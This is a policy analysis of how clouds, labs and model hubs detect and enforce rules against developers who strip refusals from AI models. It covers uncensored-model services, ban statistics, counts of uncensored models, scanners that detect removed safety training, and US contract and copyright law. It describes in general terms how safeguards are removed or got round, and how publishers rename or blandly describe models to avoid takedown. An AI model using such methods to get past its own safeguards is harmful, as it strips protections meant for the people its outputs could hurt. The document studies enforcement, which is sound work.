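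Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative drives people to places where nobody can monitor them. For example, they can run models on home computers instead of in the cloud. The argument is plausible for small developers, but some of the evidence is about people who smuggled at least $160 million worth of processors to evade American export controls. Such smugglers have more money and stronger motives than B. The argument also matters less for processor rental than for fine-tuning services, because a cloud that cannot see what B is doing loses little visibility when B leaves.

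Gomes would put some of the controls in the processors themselves, which could log training runs and limit unverified jobs. In principle, these controls could cover home computers, but not the millions of processors people already own.

The third way to leave is to pay a company for access to an uncensored model, which requires no training or special hardware. Abliteration.ai's *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway* advertises such a model to security testers, content moderators, researchers and defence contractors. A customer whose software uses OpenAI's or Anthropic's models can switch by changing little more than a web address and an access key. By default, the company does not keep customers' requests, so it would have little to examine if someone reported abuse.

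Abliteration.ai lets customers write their own rules. Under those rules, its software can allow, refuse, rewrite or redact a request, or refer it to a person. A security firm might find this more useful than a model maker's fixed rules, but it gives no protection against a customer who means harm, because that customer can choose to set no limits.

Venice.ai sells uncensored models alongside mainstream ones. 10a Labs counted 144 models in Venice.ai's catalogue, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini. The site's main uncensored text model cost $0.20 per million input tokens. Venice.ai had also paid an outside developer to make an uncensored version of a model from the French company Mistral, and reported that this version refused only 2.2% of the requests in a test.

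These services weaken one of the few advantages that clouds had. To run GLM-5.3 without refusals, a person would have had to rent or own data-centre hardware. Abliteration.ai now offers such a version on its own service. Its customers never deal with whoever supplies the processors, so a cloud that wanted to stop them would have to act against Abliteration.ai.

### When leaving is expensive

Some firms would lose far more than B by leaving. A company whose product depends on the strongest closed models may not get the same performance from open-weight models, since even GLM-5.3 clearly trailed the closed ones in CAISI's tests of hacking ability. Buying a closed model through a reseller such as Venice.ai would not exempt the company from a policy like Anthropic's, which also applies to indirect users.

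Corporate customers may also insist on security audits, uptime guarantees and a supplier they have heard of. A firm that has to leave a major cloud could lose contracts worth much more than its computing bill. Smaller clouds can meet some of these demands. Massed Compute, for instance, says it meets the standards of a common security audit and the American health-privacy law. But a hospital or bank might take months to approve a new supplier, even if its processors are available right away.

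The threat of losing an account deters a developer only if the supplier has a fair chance of discovering the breach. If $q$ is the probability that the supplier finds out and acts, and $L$ is what the developer would then lose, the expected penalty is

$$E = qL$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a cloud catches one in 10,000 customers who break a rule of this kind. A developer who would lose $20 worth of time and trouble if caught faces an expected penalty of a fifth of a cent. A firm that would lose $500,000 in contracts faces an expected penalty of only $50. Dependence on a cloud therefore does little to deter violations when the cloud can detect almost none of them. A cautious firm might still obey, because it fears a rare disaster more than the expected penalty would justify or because it has many employees who could report it.

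A firm can also move a single task to another provider. It could run its main product on Claude under Anthropic's terms while modifying an open model on another provider's processors to remove its refusals. Anthropic would have no obvious way to notice, and its terms might not forbid the work. A firm that would struggle without Claude therefore has a much stronger reason to follow Anthropic's rules for Claude than to avoid removing refusals from models in general.

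### Developers A, B and C under both tests

Developer A's fine-tuning service easily passes the visibility test, since it holds the training file and the tuned model. Leaving would take A some work, but less than it might seem. A owns the sample conversations and could train an open model on them for a few dollars. Running the chatbot would cost more. An H100 rented around the clock at $2.74 an hour costs nearly $2,000 a month, though a firm that serves many customers on shared machines would probably charge a small clinic much less. A would also need a supplier that meets the clinic's privacy obligations.

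An honest developer in A's position has no reason to leave a service that finds a real fault and explains it. But if the service wrongly rejected A's file several times without an explanation, renting a processor would become more attractive. If A switched, A would lose the service's test of the finished model.

Processor rental fails both tests for Developer B. The cloud sees a name, a card number and less than an hour of ordinary use, and B can switch to another cloud almost immediately. B's published model is easier to find, and someone might report it to the cloud, much as the Guardian's reporting alerted Microsoft. The cloud would then have to decide which of its rules, if any, B had broken.

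Developer C runs models on its own hardware, so it has no cloud to leave and is limited only by what that hardware can run. To use a model as large as GLM-5.3, C must either rent processors, which puts it in B's position, or buy access from a company like Abliteration.ai.

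## How often the terms are enforced

A rule that a supplier never acts on gives a developer little reason to obey it. The consequence test therefore depends on how often suppliers respond when someone breaks their terms. If $V$ is the number of violations in some period and $A$ is the number that the supplier acts on, the enforcement rate is

$$R = \frac{A}{V}$$

A supplier that acted on 300 of 1,500 violations would have an enforcement rate of 20%. Outsiders usually know neither number. The supplier chooses which actions to publish, and it may count closed accounts but leave out warnings and rejected training files. Even the supplier doesn't know the total number of violations, $V$, because it can count only those it has found.

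Published counts also include mistakes. If $F$ of the $A$ actions were taken against customers who had broken no rule, the true rate is $(A-F)/V$. A supplier could therefore report a very large number of bans whether it catches most offenders or catches few and bans many innocent customers.

Governments have the same difficulty measuring crime, and partly get around it by surveying people about crimes they never reported to the police. Surveys would work less well for breaches of cloud terms, because many breaches, such as Developer B removing a model's refusals, have no victim who would know about them.

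A supplier could still estimate $V$ by comparing two separate ways of finding violations. In an invented example, its software finds 300 violators, outside reports identify 50, and 10 people are on both lists. The software found a fifth of the people whom outsiders reported, so it probably found about a fifth of all violators:

$$V \approx \frac{300 \times 50}{10} = 1{,}500$$

The two methods together found 340 people, so a supplier that acted against all of them would have an enforcement rate of about 23%. If both methods tend to find the same obvious offenders, the estimate of $V$ is too low and the estimated rate is too high. Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's public totals include the overlap that this calculation needs.

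### Anthropic's 11.4 million bans

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting*. In the same six months, it received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans.

The number of bans has risen steeply, despite a fall in the first half of 2025. Anthropic's *Platform Security* reports 1.1 million for the second half of 2024. Anthropic then reported 690,000 for the first half of 2025 and, in January 2026, 1.45 million for the second half. The latest total is nearly eight times the 1.45 million figure.

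Bans may have grown eightfold partly because Anthropic gained users or improved its detection, so the increase does not show how much misuse grew. The published total is not broken down by reason, and some bans have little to do with safety. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, for example, lists opening an account from an unsupported location as a ground for a ban. A person who opens a new account after every ban can also be counted many times.

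The appeals give a rough idea of $F$, the number of wrongful bans. About 3.5% of bans led to an appeal, and about 10.6% of appeals succeeded. If the only wrongful bans were those that Anthropic overturned, there were 42,000. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed ones, there were about 1.2 million. The true number is probably well below 1.2 million, because people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal.

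The success rate of appeals has also roughly tripled, from about 3% in the second half of 2025. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more people, or it may have become more willing to admit them. By comparison, the European Commission reports that online platforms in the EU reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed internally. Most of those decisions probably concerned posts and videos, so the comparison is loose.

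None of Anthropic's figures are specifically about fine-tuning. Firms fine-tune Claude through Amazon's cloud, so Anthropic's count of banned accounts might not include a firm that lost access there.

### OpenAI's partial counts

OpenAI publishes less about bans. For the first half of 2026, its *Trust & transparency* page lists 794 government requests for user data and 126,597 child sexual abuse reports to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. It gives no total for suspended accounts or appeals.

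More detailed figures exist for the EU, where the Digital Services Act requires online services to report how they moderate content. According to OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, its figures cover ChatGPT, its search function, the customised chatbots called GPTs, the developer forum and the Sora video generator. The letter does not list the fine-tuning service or the API, through which a developer's software sends requests to a tuned model. An OpenAI customer like Developer A would appear in the figures only for breaking the rules on one of the listed services, such as the forum.

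The EU figures also don't clearly show how many accounts were closed. OpenAI includes warnings in its suspension figures, and when one piece of content leads to several actions, it counts each one separately.

OpenAI has disclosed more about its procedure. Its *DSA Transparency Report* for 2024 says that human reviewers typically determine the violations behind an account closure, and that a person also reviews appeals. But when a customer, rvarella, asked about a rejected appeal in *Account Deactivated* on OpenAI's forum, the reply acknowledged a known issue that had wrongly deactivated some accounts.

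When OpenAI moderated content on its own initiative in the EU in 2024, it always did so under its terms, never directly under the law. This is typical of platforms, which took 99% of their moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 to enforce their own terms, according to the European Commission. Most day-to-day moderation on the internet clearly enforces private rules, though the same may not be true of fine-tuning.

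OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months from early 2027, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). It has not committed to including account bans. In the same announcement, OpenAI disclosed that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter. It did not give the number of users or conversations they came from, so readers cannot calculate a referral rate, and it gave no figure for any earlier quarter.

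For a fine-tuning customer, the most likely penalties are a rejected training file and a blocked model. A supplier could easily count both, since its software makes the decision and notifies the customer. Small developers would learn much more if the supplier published the number of jobs submitted, rejected and later accepted than if it published a total that also included fraudsters, spammers and people in unsupported countries.

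### Counting uncensored models from outside

Model hubs are easier to study because their contents are public. Anyone can search Hugging Face for models advertised as not refusing requests and see which are still available.

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the largest such count of language models that includes older ones. The researchers searched Hugging Face for terms such as "uncensored" and for the names of popular models, and collected 17,104 candidates. They used the publishers' descriptions to map which models and data sets each candidate came from. They then trained software on 1,218 models known to be uncensored and an equal number known to have safeguards. The software classified the rest partly by their related models and data sets, because a model fine-tuned from an uncensored one on harmful data, for example, is probably uncensored too. By July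 2025 it had identified 11,598 uncensored models.

The method depends on what publishers write, so it can miss a model whose publisher wrote nothing or lied. To check the results, Lin and colleagues sent 55 harmful requests to each of 84 models classed as uncensored and 22 classed as censored. The uncensored models answered 69% of the requests on average, and the censored ones 23%. The researchers identified refusals by searching for stock phrases, so they would have counted a refusal in unusual words as an answer.

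The total includes models that never had any safeguards to remove. The most downloaded is Mistral-7B-v0.1, a base model with almost 20 million downloads. GPT-J, an older research model, is also on the list. Downloads of these models are weak evidence of demand for uncensored models, because developers use base models for many ordinary projects.

Lin and colleagues found that 1,916 of the models, or 16.5%, carried the label "Not-For-All-Audiences". They treat the label as Hugging Face's own finding that a model violates its content policy, but this is doubtful because publishers can add the label themselves, as no-mad of Hugging Face asked UnfilteredAI to do. Some publishers may have added it unprompted, as a warning or even as an advertisement.

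The 16.5% is not an enforcement rate for two further reasons. First, labelled models can still be downloaded. Second, the researchers could collect only models that were still online, so any that Hugging Face deleted before July 2025 are missing from both the numerator and the denominator.

The same study identified 52 web applications that ran on uncensored open models, 98 models in all. 25 of those models (25.5%) were used in breach of a licence that restricted commercial use, and nearly half of the applications were involved. Because these breaches concern money rather than safety, they can't be used to estimate how often developers ignore a clause on guardrails. But licensors can see little of how their models are used. For 30 of the 52 applications, the researchers identified the model by monitoring network traffic. One erotic role-play service, Muah.AI, had renamed its models, apparently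 to hide their origin.

### Why the totals differ

In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, 10a Labs counted 3,471 original uncensored models on Hugging Face, less than a third of Lin and colleagues' total. Its researchers searched for 55 terms, some in Chinese or Japanese, and looked through everything that known producers had published. GPT-5 then sorted the 17,727 results and rejected about 30% as irrelevant. Nobody checked a sample of GPT-5's decisions, so its error rate is unknown.

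Most of the difference between the two totals comes from compressed copies. After someone publishes an uncensored model, other people often store its weights less precisely so that it fits on an ordinary computer, then upload the result as a separate model. Lin and colleagues included these copies in their total, while 10a Labs counted 8,164 of them separately from the originals. The totals are close when the categories match.

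| | Lin and colleagues | 10a Labs |
|---|---|---|
| Publication dates covered | March 2022 to July 2025 | January 2024 to early March 2026 |
| Originals and merged models | About 2,950 | 4,018 |
| Compressed copies | 8,647 | 8,164 |
| Total | 11,598 | 12,182 |
| Models that never had safeguards | Included | Excluded |

Merged models combine the weights of several others. The totals agree partly by luck, because the studies cover different periods and only one excludes ordinary base models. But in both studies, copies outnumber originals by at least two to one.

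In July 2026, by a narrower count, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged with one of three common names for removed safeguards, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*. That count leaves out models whose publishers used other words.

The supply of uncensored models is also growing. Producers released about 89 original ones a month until late 2025, when a tool that automates the process appeared, and about 338 a month afterwards. A hub that removed 100 a month would have kept pace before the tool appeared but would now fall further behind every month.

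### Deleting one producer's 192 originals

Deleting original models accomplishes little once other people have copied them. One of the most prolific producers had published 192 originals, from which others had made about 1,800 compressed copies. If Hugging Face deleted all 192 originals, it would remove less than a tenth of the combined total. The rest would remain under other people's accounts, in the format that most home users want.

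The hub could go after the copies too. Suppose it finds and deletes each version of a model with probability $p$, and that each success is independent of the others. With $k$ versions online, the chance that at least one survives is

$$P(\text{survival}) = 1 - p^{k}$$

For an original and nine copies, $k$ is 10. A hub that caught 90% of all versions would still leave at least one available about 65% of the time. For a 90% chance of removing all ten, it would have to catch about 99% of versions.

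Deleting a whole family of copies is easier than the assumption of independence suggests. Most copies are labeled with the model they came from. Lin and colleagues used these labels to map the copies' origins, and a hub could use them to find the copies it wanted to delete. It could also start with the people who make the copies. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* traces 52% of compressed copies to three accounts, and calls compression the narrowest point in the supply chain.

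Closing those accounts would also harm people who had done nothing wrong, because they would lose access to the accounts' other models. One of the three had published more than 26,000 models, only a small share of them uncensored. Another of the three has already disappeared from Hugging Face, along with its 936 uncensored copies. 10a Labs does not say why, and the owner may have deleted them.

Hugging Face can't remove copies of a model from other sites. Lin and colleagues found 3,826 of the uncensored models in their study, a third of the total, on at least one of five other hubs, mainly OpenCSG and ModelScope. After the researchers notified all the hubs, two of them, OpenCSG and WiseModel, promised improvements. Someone who downloaded a model before it was deleted can also upload it again under a new name.

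### Image tools that run on Hugging Face's own machines

Hugging Face also runs some models itself, in free demonstrations called Spaces that visitors can use in a web browser. Shutting down a Space stops that demonstration immediately, even if the model's weights survive elsewhere.

AI Forensics, a European research group, examined these tools in three ways for *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026). The researchers first collected up to 100 of the most popular Spaces for each of 14 kinds of generative task, and had a language model read the code of those that produce images or video. Only 3% checked the output, and none checked the user's request or uploaded picture. The audit covered code written by the Space's author, so it would miss a safeguard built into the model itself.

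The researchers then tested nine models behind prominent image-editing Spaces. They gave each model an AI-generated picture of a person and asked it directly to undress that person. Seven complied. The test was small, with only nine models and one request, but such an open request should have been easy to refuse.

Finally, they set up image-editing Spaces of their own, which they did not advertise for sexual use, and recorded what visitors asked for. The Spaces always returned an error message instead of a picture. Over a week they received 1,081 different requests, of which 73% were sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% were to undress or sexualise someone in an uploaded picture, nearly always a woman, and 6.7% targeted a minor.

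Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73% a lower bound for this reason, but it could also be too high. They counted requests rather than people, and every request failed. A visitor determined to undress somebody may have tried ten wordings, while one who wanted to remove a background may have gone to another site after the first error. It is also unclear how many of the pictures showed real people. Even so, a few unadvertised pages received hundreds of such requests in a week, enough to establish that the problem is common.

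These results cannot be added to the counts of uncensored language models. Many image models have no refusals to remove, and a Space can break Hugging Face's ban on sexual images made without consent while running an unaltered model. A lack of filters is also not a violation in itself. The findings show how many tools lack protection, but not how often Hugging Face acts after learning of a breach.

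### The removal of one GLM-5.3 model

In early October 2026 Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose publisher had removed its refusals and advertised it for offensive cyberattacks. Stokel-Walker found that similar models stayed up. The same publisher still offered another version of GLM-5.3 with its refusals removed, though users had to accept conditions before downloading it. The publisher said this version refused only 7.5% of harmful requests.

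The obvious explanation is that Hugging Face objected to how the model was advertised. Its content policy covers models designed to attack computer systems, and the model's name was enough to show that it was designed for this. The publisher's other version may be just as capable, but its name doesn't mention attacks. If Hugging Face reasoned this way, a developer can keep a model online by describing it more blandly.

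Yet Hugging Face did not apply even that standard consistently. Another publisher's GLM-5.3 remained available, though it was described as built for offensive cybersecurity and its creators claimed to have tested it by producing ransomware and software that records a victim's keystrokes. Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one model and left others. It may have received a complaint only about the one it removed. According to Lin and colleagues, the company does not screen for uncensored models and acts only after users report them.

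This record suggests that Developer B, who published an uncensored model with no description, runs a small risk of having it removed. Removal would probably be little more than an inconvenience, because the publisher in October lost one model but kept the account.

NVIDIA's next decisions matter more now that it has bought Hugging Face. NVIDIA sells the processors that people run these models on, and it has dropped the guardrail clause from many of its own licences, so it has no evident commercial reason to want stricter rules. But its large corporate customers might object to being associated with ransomware.

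### Models of real people and the move from Civitai

The clearest violations on Hugging Face involve image models of real people. Most are LoRA add-ons that make an image generator reproduce a particular person's face and body. People shared them on Civitai until the site banned them in 2025, and users then moved thousands of them to Hugging Face. 404 Media reported that Civitai acted under pressure from payment companies.

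Civitai could not easily ignore pressure from its own suppliers, the companies that processed its customers' payments. That pressure changed the site's rules for everyone at once, which complaints about individual models could not do. But the models survived in an archive that users organised, and a public search tool helped people find them there.

Hugging Face bans sexual content made without consent, but the models were still on the site a week after 404 Media's article, according to *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* by Transformer, an AI news site. Transformer found dozens of models with explicit file names, including one that had been online for almost five months and produced sexual images of an actress with a teenager's appearance.

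Brigitte Tousignant, Hugging Face's head of communications, replied that its team was "always working on identifying content that goes against our guidelines" and invited reports of specific cases. She did not answer when asked whether the company was looking for such models itself. After Transformer sent the addresses of all the models it had reviewed, Hugging Face removed some of them. It left others up, including a video model whose description referred to a film the actress had made at 15, and it did not ban the most prolific uploaders.

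This episode comes closer than any of the large studies to a measured enforcement rate. The journalists had a list of apparent violations, the company received it, and anyone could check what happened next. The company enforced its terms against some of the reported violations, but not all. The rate for unreported ones appears to have been very low, since the models had been easy to find for months. The problem continued after the publicity, and in June 2026 Transformer reported that Hugging Face was hosting tools for undressing senior American political figures.

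### Could a hub check every upload?

Lin and colleagues considered it impractical to test the roughly 700,000 language models on Hugging Face in mid-2024, because installing each one takes at least 10 minutes. That is true for a university laboratory, but a company could do it. Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, needed two to three minutes per model to try 20 harmful requests on an A100 processor. Installing and testing 700,000 models at 13 minutes each would take about 152,000 hours and cost about $205,000 at the $1.35 an hour that Mills lists for an A100. Messenger's models had at most nine billion weights, and larger ones would cost more to test, but after the first round Hugging Face would only have to test newly uploaded models.

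Messenger also built a faster scanner that doesn't need the model to generate answers. It measures how differently the model represents harmful and harmless requests internally, since removing safety training often blurs that difference. A scan takes 10 to 40 seconds. In a test, the scanner classified 10 of 14 models correctly. One fine-tuned model it missed complied with 97% of harmful requests, although its internal measurements looked normal. A hub could use such a scanner to choose which models to test properly, but not to decide which to delete.

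Deciding what the hub should do with the results is harder. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, an official release, had one of the worst scores in Messenger's study, complying with 95% of the harmful requests. A minimum refusal rate would therefore exclude some official releases along with the altered copies. Comparing a model's refusal rates before and after it was altered would avoid this and would catch Developer B. The hub would still have to determine whether a developer removed the refusals deliberately or weakened them by accident.

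### Casual users and determined ones

Removing models from the most convenient places should reduce their use, even when determined people can find copies elsewhere, because many people seem to use whatever is easiest to find, often from a few sources. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* identifies 1,643 applications on GitHub that use or recommend uncensored models. About 30% rely on a single family of models, mainly because Ollama, a popular program for running models at home, offers that family in its catalogue. New applications also multiplied in mid-2025, as Ollama matured and months before the number of uncensored models rose.

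Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, makes a similar point to Stokel-Walker. Determined criminals could remove a model's safeguards themselves, but that is very different from offering the result to everyone. The argument is strongest for tools that undress people, because a teenager who wants to humiliate a classmate is much less likely to set up an image model at home than to use a free web page. The argument is weaker for cyberattacks, because the people most able to do serious damage are also the most able to find another copy of the model.

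One argument for leaving uncensored models up is that they have ordinary uses. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a widely used tool for removing refusals, told Stokel-Walker that doing so only "turns a model into an answering machine". Weidmann has an obvious interest in saying so, but the studies give his claim some support. Lin and colleagues found 229 open-source applications that used uncensored models and judged only 14 of them to be designed for malicious services. 10a Labs classed 25% of its larger collection as malicious and called the other 75% ambiguous. These shares differ widely because the groups used different definitions, and 10a Labs again relied on an AI classifier. In both collections, most applications had at least a plausible legitimate use.

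Research depends on these models as well. Messenger needed five uncensored models that other people had published to test the scanner. Public hosting also lets outsiders count models, trace their origins and notice when a new tool speeds up production. If hubs drove all sharing of these models onto private channels, nobody could repeat the studies by Lin and colleagues or 10a Labs.

Andrew Arditi, whose research helped explain how refusals work inside a model, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn". That position is reasonable for general-purpose language models, since the benefit of deletion is modest and part of the burden falls on honest users. It is much harder to defend for an add-on that exists to make sexual images of one real woman. No security tester needs such an add-on, and Hugging Face's rules already forbid what it produces, yet in 2025 the company left some of these files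 online after journalists sent it the links.

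## Whether courts would uphold the terms

A supplier can close an account without going to court. It needs a court to get money from a developer or an order against someone who already has the weights. To win a claim for breach of contract, it must show that the developer agreed to the terms, that the law permits the term at issue, that the developer broke it, and that a court can provide a remedy.

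Moderate doubts about each point add up. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a supplier has a 70% chance on each point once it has won the ones before. Its chance of winning the case is

$$0.7^4 \approx 0.24$$

*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) covers these points and the alternatives to a contract claim under American law. Henderson is a computer scientist at Princeton, and Lemley is a law professor at Stanford. They conclude that AI companies and policymakers should not rely much on the terms.

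### Whether the developer agreed

American courts look at how a website presented its terms. They enforce "clickwrap" terms, where the user has to click to agree. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, does not enforce "browsewrap" terms, which are only posted somewhere on the site. It places "sign-in wraps" between the two. In a sign-in wrap, a notice next to the sign-in button states that continuing means accepting the terms.

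Showing that users agreed to the terms is rarely a problem for a supplier whose customers open accounts. Anyone who downloads a Llama model from Meta's official page also has to click to agree. But people often re-upload open models with the licence changed or missing, and someone who downloads one of those copies may not have agreed to any terms.

### When copyright law overrides a contract

Federal copyright law overrides, or preempts, state laws that create rights equivalent to copyright. Contract law is state law, so a company may be unable to use a contract to stop people from copying material that Congress left free to copy.

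Courts disagree about when copyright law overrides a contract. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit held that an ordinary contract between two parties is not equivalent to copyright, and many courts have followed it. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, took a stricter view in 2022. Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, accused Google of copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms. Genius did not own the copyright in the lyrics. The court dismissed the claim because Genius was in effect asking for control over copying, which is a matter for copyright law.

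Judge Alsup of a federal court in California went further in *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024). Bright Data had collected and sold public posts from the social network X, whose users own what they write. Alsup ruled that X could not use its terms to "entrench its own private copyright system". He distinguished terms imposed on hundreds of millions of users from a contract negotiated between two sophisticated companies.

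Henderson and Lemley think bans on training a competing model are the most likely to fail in court. Bans on harmful uses, such as impersonation or creating malicious code, have a better chance because they protect privacy or public safety and have little to do with copying.

A ban on removing a model's safeguards is harder to classify. Its purpose is safety, but it restricts modification, which copyright law also controls. A court that followed the Genius decision might uphold Meta's ban on fraud and strike down its ban on removing safety measures. It is uncertain how a judge would weigh the ban's safety purpose against its restriction on modification.

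### Proof and remedies

A supplier also has to prove the breach. If the clause covers only intentional circumvention, evidence that a model now refuses fewer requests is not enough, since harmless training data can have the same effect.

Even a supplier that proves a breach may gain little. Contract damages normally compensate the supplier for its own losses. If Developer B removes the refusals from a free model and a stranger uses it for fraud, the victims lose money but the model's maker may not. Henderson and Lemley expect damages to be similarly hard to establish when model outputs are misused. An injunction, such as a court order requiring B to take the model down, would be more useful, but it would not bind strangers who had already copied the model.

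### Someone who agreed to nothing

A contract binds only the people who made it, so a model's maker cannot use one to sue someone who downloaded a re-uploaded copy and never saw the licence. The maker would need a property right in the weights, such as copyright, which binds everyone. Henderson and Lemley doubt that the maker has one.

First, copyright requires a human author. In 2023 the US Copyright Office compared writing a prompt for an AI system to giving instructions to a commissioned artist. The person says what they want, but the machine determines how it is expressed, so the person is not the author of the result. Henderson and Lemley apply the same reasoning to model weights, since engineers choose the training data and method but software sets the individual numbers.

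The second is that copyright does not cover procedures or methods of operation, and weights are in effect a procedure for turning inputs into outputs. One objection is that copyright protects object code, the ones and zeros of an ordinary program, which is just as functional and which hardly anyone can read. Henderson and Lemley reply that object code is mostly a translation of something a programmer wrote by hand, and weights are not.

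A maker could also try to claim the weights as a compilation of its training data, but it usually doesn't own that data, and taking nearly everything available on the web involves little creative selection. The maker would also have to argue that the model contains its training data, which would help the authors and publishers who are suing AI companies. Copyright probably protects the software that runs a model, but users can easily replace that software.

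This argument is persuasive, though the Copyright Office was writing about outputs, not weights. A maker could reply that safety training involves a good deal of human work. But that work would more naturally give the maker copyright in the sample refusals people write than in the weights that training produces.

In 2023, Meta tried to assert copyright over its first Llama model without going to court. It sent takedown notices to websites hosting unofficial copies, but gave up as the copies spread and people began to contest the notices.

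### The open-source precedent

The best reply from defenders of model licences is that courts have enforced open-source licences, which also let strangers copy a work on certain terms. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), the Federal Circuit held that the terms of an open-source software licence were enforceable copyright conditions. Someone who breaks such a condition loses permission to copy the work and can be sued for infringement.

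But the licensor in that case held a copyright. If copyright doesn't protect weights, people don't need the maker's permission to copy them, so withdrawing that permission makes no difference.

Even if the weights are copyrighted, only some license terms count as conditions. Courts treat the others as ordinary promises, which the licensor can enforce only under contract law. In *MDY v. Blizzard*, a 2010 case about computer games, the Ninth Circuit required a connection between the condition and one of the rights that copyright grants. A ban on weakening guardrails meets this requirement because copyright covers modification. For the same reason, federal copyright law could preempt the ban if the weights have no copyright. The table sets out the likely results.

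| Rule | If weights have copyright | If weights have no copyright |
|---|---|---|
| Licence ends if a guardrail is weakened, as in NVIDIA's older licences | Probably enforceable as a copyright condition | Contract claim only, with a real risk of preemption |
| No use for fraud | Probably a contract claim only | Contract claim only, with a lower risk of preemption |

### Laws against hacking

A maker with no contract or copyright claim might turn to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people who may lawfully use a computer system break this law only if they enter a part of the system that is closed to them, not merely by using the system for a forbidden purpose. Some scholars argue that removing a model's refusals could count as such entry, because it unlocks abilities the maker had blocked.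 Henderson and Lemley call this a stretch when the maker has published the weights, since it has already given everyone access to the whole model.

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids circumventing technical locks on copyrighted works. In 2024, the Copyright Office took the position that getting around an AI model's guardrails, including by fine-tuning, is not circumvention under this law.

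### Microsoft's suit over stolen accounts

Henderson and Lemley wrote that model makers had suspended some accounts, but that none had tried to enforce its terms through "monetary penalties or injunctive relief". But Microsoft had sought both in December 2024, when it sued ten unidentified people in Virginia over the abuse of its Azure OpenAI service. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) calls the group Storm-2139. Some members built the tools used in the abuse, others adapted and supplied them, and the rest used them to make images.

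According to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), the group used stolen customer credentials to reach DALL·E, OpenAI's image generator, and made thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities made without their consent. Microsoft named four defendants, who appeared to live in Iran, Hong Kong, Britain and Vietnam.

Early in the suit, a judge let Microsoft seize a website that the company described as instrumental to the scheme, according to Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024). The first filing also helped Microsoft learn more about how the group worked.

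Yet Microsoft did not sue for breach of contract. According to CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures*, its original complaint relied on the hacking law, the DMCA, trademark law, a racketeering law, and two claims under Virginia law: trespass to its computers and interference with contracts. The amended complaint used the same grounds. It included three users who, as far as Microsoft could tell, had made nothing that broke its content rules. Microsoft accused them of getting in with stolen credentials, which fits the hacking law even after *Van Buren*.

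These laws also offered Microsoft better remedies than a contract would. Under the DMCA, it could claim between $200 and $2,500 for each act of circumvention without proving its losses. It alleged at least 2,500 acts, for a total of between $500,000 and $6.25 million. Microsoft claimed in part that the defendants had circumvented its content filters. That is hard to reconcile with the Copyright Office's position on guardrails, but the defendants had also allegedly used stolen keys to reach software on Microsoft's machines. Someone who fine-tunes downloaded weights doesn't use stolen keys or reach software on Microsoft's machines.

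This case therefore does not contradict Henderson and Lemley's statement, because Microsoft did not ask the court to enforce its terms. The suit is good evidence that a supplier can act against intruders, but weak evidence that it can act against customers who break the rules.

### xAI's suit and Anthropic's complaint

The statement is nonetheless out of date. In July 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued a man it accuses of using its chatbot Grok to make child sexual abuse material. Quartz (2026) reports that xAI asked for damages, a permanent injunction barring him from Grok, and a declaration that he had violated its terms of service. Tech Brew's *xAI sues a man for misusing Grok* says this is probably the first time an AI lab has sued a user over how they used its product. Henderson and Lemley had expected such suits.

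xAI says that Grok refused the man's requests and that he kept rewording them to get around its safeguards. As The Next Web's *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* points out, this shifts responsibility from the system to the user. xAI faces several lawsuits that blame Grok for sexual images made without consent, so a ruling that the user was at fault could be worth far more to it than any damages.

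The case also favours the supplier about as much as any could, because the material is illegal whatever the terms say and the alleged misuse took place on xAI's own service. A victory for xAI would not settle whether Meta could sue someone for removing a model's refusals at home.

In a commercial dispute in February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, of breaking its terms by using Claude's answers to improve their own models. The companies had generated more than 16 million exchanges through thousands of fraudulent accounts, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic publicly urged "rapid, coordinated action" by the industry and policymakers. *License to Distill*, an analysis by the investment firm Variant, treats a lawsuit by Anthropic as a hypothetical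 and lists the claims it might make.

Henderson and Lemley give reasons why a lab might hesitate to sue. Bans on competition are the clauses courts are most likely to reject, and a company that trained its models on other people's websites would get little sympathy when it objected to similar treatment. A loss could also set a precedent that weakens the lab's other terms.

### Suspension and fear of a lawsuit

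Suppliers can enforce their terms without going to court by closing accounts, though this works only against people who need the account. American law gives companies wide freedom to choose their customers, so a supplier can ban a developer for breaking a clause that a court would refuse to enforce. In January 2024, for instance, OpenAI banned a developer who had built a chatbot imitating Dean Phillips, a presidential candidate.

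Terms may also deter people who don't know that a court would reject them. *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) examines the terms of 86 AI tools and cites earlier research which found that a term can keep frightening people after the law has made it void. The paper covers clauses on copyright and legal disputes, not safety rules, but a developer who reads a ban on removing safeguards also has no easy way to tell whether it is valid.

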